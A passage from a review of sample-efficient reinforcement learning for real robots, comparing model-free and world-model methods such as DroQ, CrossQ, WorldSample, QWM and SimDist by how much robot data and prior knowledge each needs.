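After 1,000 random steps at the start, the agent made 20 critic updates and one policy update between consecutive actions, for a total of about 380,000 critic updates. Each set of 20 had to fit into the twentieth of a second between actions. An earlier version of the program, written in another programming framework, was too slow for this, but the final version could make 2,400 critic updates per second on a laptop.

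The agent, DroQ, is a version of SAC whose critic uses layer normalisation and dropout to limit the overestimation that frequent updates can cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In simulation, SAC with 20 updates per step but no regularisation needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. REDQ, which uses a larger set of critics, needed about 5,000 fewer. Dropout alone did about as well as REDQ, and layer normalisation alone did better. Smith and colleagues concluded that using a suitable technique matters more than which one is chosen.

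Each joint could move only about 0.2 or 0.4 radians (11 or 23 degrees) from a default pose, so even random actions kept the legs in a useful position. When the simulated robot could use the full range, it made no progress.

Later work shows that many updates per step are not essential. *Gait in Eight* (Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues, 2025) used CrossQ, a version of SAC that normalises the critic differently and needs only one update per step. Its four-legged robot reached 0.85 metres per second in an office after 20,000 steps. With SAC and 20 updates per step, the robot reached only 0.013 metres per second, but it also acted half as often and used a different filter to smooth its movements, so the algorithm may not explain the whole difference.

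### Three minutes or 18,000 steps

World models have improved too. Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*, reduced what the model has to learn. The motion of a robot with joint angles q follows the equation

M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = B τ + τₑ

The terms on the left describe the robot's inertia, the forces that arise from its motion, and gravity. Bτ is the effect of the motors. Engineers can calculate all of these from the robot's design. Only τₑ, the effect of ground contact and friction, is unknown. Neural networks learn to predict τₑ, and the equation then gives the next state.

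The rest of the method resembles MBPO, with simulated rollouts that grow to 20 steps as the model improves. In simulated tests, the same algorithm learned more slowly and reached a lower reward when the model had to learn all the dynamics from data. On hard ground, the real robot reached 0.98 metres per second after three minutes of data.

| | World model | Actions per second | Steps | Robot data |
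|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Learned | 20 | 72,000 | 60 minutes |
| Smith and colleagues | None | 20 | 20,000 | 17 minutes |
| Bohlinger and colleagues | None | 40 | 20,000 | 8 minutes |
| Levy and colleagues | Known physics and learned forces | 100 | 18,000 | 3 minutes |

The model-based method in the last row needed less than a fifth as much data as DroQ when measured in minutes, but almost the same amount when measured in steps. Both measures have some justification. Wear on the robot depends mostly on how long it moves. Observations a hundredth of a second apart are nearly identical, so 100 steps per second do not provide five times as much information as 20.

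Neither measure includes all the time training takes. Bohlinger and colleagues' eight minutes of forward walking took 17 to 30 minutes, mainly because people had to reset the robot after falls and turn it around at the edge of the training area. The three-minute method also relied on a motion capture system to measure the robot's speed and on a built-in stepping rhythm that the policy adjusted, while DroQ could train outdoors on a lawn or a hiking trail.

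### Robot arms and generated video

Wu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for Dreamer on two robot arms, which had to move objects between bins using camera images. Dreamer learned to do this in 8 to 10 hours and came close to the speed of a person operating the arm. Rainbow learned only to pick up an object and drop it in the same bin. But on a small wheeled robot, DrQ-v2, a model-free agent designed for images, matched Dreamer. The arm experiments did not include a model-free agent with the high replay ratios and regularisation that later made such agents much more data-efficient.

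Xue, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSample*, made a more direct comparison in July 2026. They started with HIL-SERL, a model-free method that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from a person who can take control. WorldSample adds transitions from a video model:

1. The robot attempts the task, and the program stores the images and actions.
2. The program takes a stored sequence and changes its actions slightly. It multiplies each type of movement by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2 and adds a little noise.
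3. Starting from the real first image, the video model generates what the cameras would have shown. A separate reward model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
4. The program selects a mixture of generated successes and failures, using the critic's values to keep the mixture from making the critic too optimistic or too pessimistic.
5. The agent trains on real and generated transitions. The generated share never exceeds 30% and is smaller while the policy is still uncertain about what to do.

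Meanwhile, the video model keeps training on new attempts. This was essential, because a model fine-tuned only on demonstrations predicted images badly. Fine-tuning on the robot's own attempts instead made the average squared pixel error roughly 65 times lower. Demonstrations contain few mistakes, so the model learns little from them about what happens when something goes wrong.

The comparison includes two other methods that use the video model. VLAW imitates real demonstrations and generated successes, while WMPO improves its policy entirely inside the model. The table shows success rates on a real robot arm.

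| Task | HIL-SERL | VLAW | WMPO | WorldSample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster button | 84% | 86% | 90% | 95% |
| Insert a block into a hole | 63% | 47% | 82% | 95% |
| Pick out the right object | 66% | 78% | 72% | 95% |
| Pick up and place an object | 55% | 76% | 78% | 84% |
| Move a ring to another peg | 10% | 32% | 23% | 42% |
| Average | 56% | 64% | 69% | 82% |

WorldSample's average success rate is 26 percentage points higher than the model-free method's, although the abstract reports a 28% improvement. Training time fell from 83 minutes to about 65. In the abstract, Xue and colleagues emphasise a 59% reduction in training steps, but they describe this as a saving in computation and measure physical interaction by training time. By that measure, WorldSample reduced the robot data needed by less than a quarter.

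Xue and colleagues report that the other two model-based methods trailed WorldSample most on insertion and on assembly, the task with the ring. They attribute this to the quality of the generated data, because the video model has more trouble with precise contact. The insertion results fit this pattern, with VLAW 48 points behind. The assembly results fit it only when the gap is measured relative to WorldSample's low score on that task. In percentage points, the average gap is larger for picking out the right object. On average, both methods still outperformed HIL-SERL.

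Tests on the insertion task suggest that the way the agent uses generated data matters, but the pattern is odd:

| Version | Success | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full WorldSample | 95% | 30 minutes |
| No control of the generated share | 61% | 48 minutes |
| No selection of generated data | 76% | 36 minutes |
| Neither | 86% | 69 minutes |
| HIL-SERL | 63% | 60 minutes |

Removing both controls led to a higher success rate than removing either one alone. This has no obvious explanation, so differences between training runs may account for part of these results.

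### Keeping predictions out of the training data

QWM, the method in *Q-Learning With World Models* (August 2026), trains the policy and critic only on real transitions, which keeps the model's errors out of the critic's targets. It uses the model only to help choose actions, where real experience can correct the model's mistakes, as van Hasselt and colleagues argued in 2019.

Before each action, the policy proposes eight candidates. The model predicts where each one leads, the policy proposes further actions there, and the search continues along the most promising path for a few steps. The score of a candidate a is

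score = ½ [ Q(s, a) + r + λ V(s′) ]

where r is the reward, V(s′) is the value that the search finds for the predicted next state, and λ is a small weight. Suppose λ is 0.2 and no reward comes immediately. An action with a Q value of 0.50 that leads to a state worth 0.40 scores 0.29. Another, with a Q value of 0.48 that leads to a state worth 0.70, scores 0.31, so the agent takes it. With such a small λ, the search can change the decision when the critic rates two actions almost equally, but it rarely overrules a strong preference.

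The tests used two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, so they show what might work on a robot arm without the difficulties of real hardware. On the four Robomimic tasks, which range from lifting an object to hanging up a tool, QWM learned faster than strong model-free agents. On two of the five LIBERO tasks with camera images, it learned clearly faster than its model-free base, and on the other three it reached similar or better final results. These results are reported as learning curves, without a table of success rates. For LIBERO, the search ran during data collection but not during evaluation, because generating video was too slow.

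Two older model-based agents, TD-MPC2 and EfficientZero V2, succeeded on only the easiest Robomimic task. But EfficientZero V2 made 0.4 updates per step, as its developers recommend, while QWM made 20. Comparing QWM with its base agents is more informative because only the search differs.

This success contrasts with Chang and colleagues' finding that adding a planner to MR.Q usually made it worse. The results may differ because QWM considers only actions from its policy, which also learns from demonstrations, while most of the plans in the MR.Q tests started out random. Considering too many candidates could also reduce QWM's performance, probably because a wider search is more likely to find an action whose value the model or critic overestimates.

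A world model can also help a robot keep track of objects it can no longer see. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (Gao, Anilkumar and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small humanoid robot to dribble a ball into a goal. The ball often left the camera's view. A recurrent world model learned to predict the ball's position, and the agent used the model's internal state as its memory. The critic learned only from recorded transitions.

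This agent scored nine goals over 7,000 steps. An agent with ordinary recurrent memory scored four, and one without memory scored none. This is weak evidence because each agent had only one training run and the runs differed in length. When the run with ordinary memory ended after 40 minutes, the predictive agent had scored only five goals. In simulation, with five runs per agent, predictive memory sped up learning, but both recurrent agents had similar success rates after 100,000 steps. These results support the idea, left open by the Craftax experiments, that learning to predict can teach an agent what to remember. However, the predictive agent's memory was also designed to treat visible and hidden balls differently, so prediction may not explain the whole gain.

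### Counting data from before training

The number of new robot steps can understate the data used if the robot also learns from other sources. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier controller for the A1 that trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about four and a half months of experience, and none on the robot. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) reports stable walking on real robots from a few seconds of expert demonstrations, without trial and error. Those few seconds are so useful because the expert can already walk, but the count leaves out the data needed to produce the expert.

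*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) shows how much learning can happen before a robot trains in the real world. Its method, SimDist, trains a world model in a simulator on data from an expert policy and from weaker policies that make mistakes. On the real robot, it updates only the part of the model that predicts the next latent state. The networks that interpret observations and estimate rewards and values stay fixed. They can work even if the simulator is not exact, because they only need to rank situations correctly, such as rating a peg closer to its hole above one farther away.

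With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist improved performance on two manipulation and two walking tasks, while other methods of adapting a pretrained agent made little progress or got worse. The robot does not have to learn which situations are valuable from so little data, because that knowledge comes from simulation.

| System | New robot data | Other data and knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer, walking | 1 hour | A reward that guides the robot in stages |
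| DroQ, walking | 17 minutes | A learned reset policy and a narrow range of actions |
| Physics-based model, walking | 3 minutes | Equations of motion and a stepping rhythm |
| WorldSample, manipulation | 24 to 120 minutes per task | 20 demonstrations per task, human corrections and a pretrained video model |
| Humanoid robot, football | 7,000 steps | 50 demonstrations |
| SimDist, walking and manipulation | 15 to 30 minutes | A simulator, its data and expert policies |

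These kinds of prior data take different amounts of effort to obtain. A general video model can serve many tasks, so the effort per task may be small. Demonstrations usually have to come from a person doing the specific task. Corrections during training are also a kind of demonstration. On the insertion task, people corrected the robot for 24% of WorldSample's training (about 7 minutes) and 27% of HIL-SERL's (about 16 minutes).

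Prior data can also favour one side of a comparison. QWM and its model-free baselines used the same demonstrations, but for LIBERO, QWM also had a 5-billion-parameter video model pretrained on other video. Similarly, WorldSample and HIL-SERL had the same 20 demonstrations per task, but only WorldSample had a pretrained video model. WorldSample's lead is evidence that a pretrained world model can reduce the time a robot needs to learn, but the experiment does not show whether a model trained only on the robot's own data would have the same advantage.
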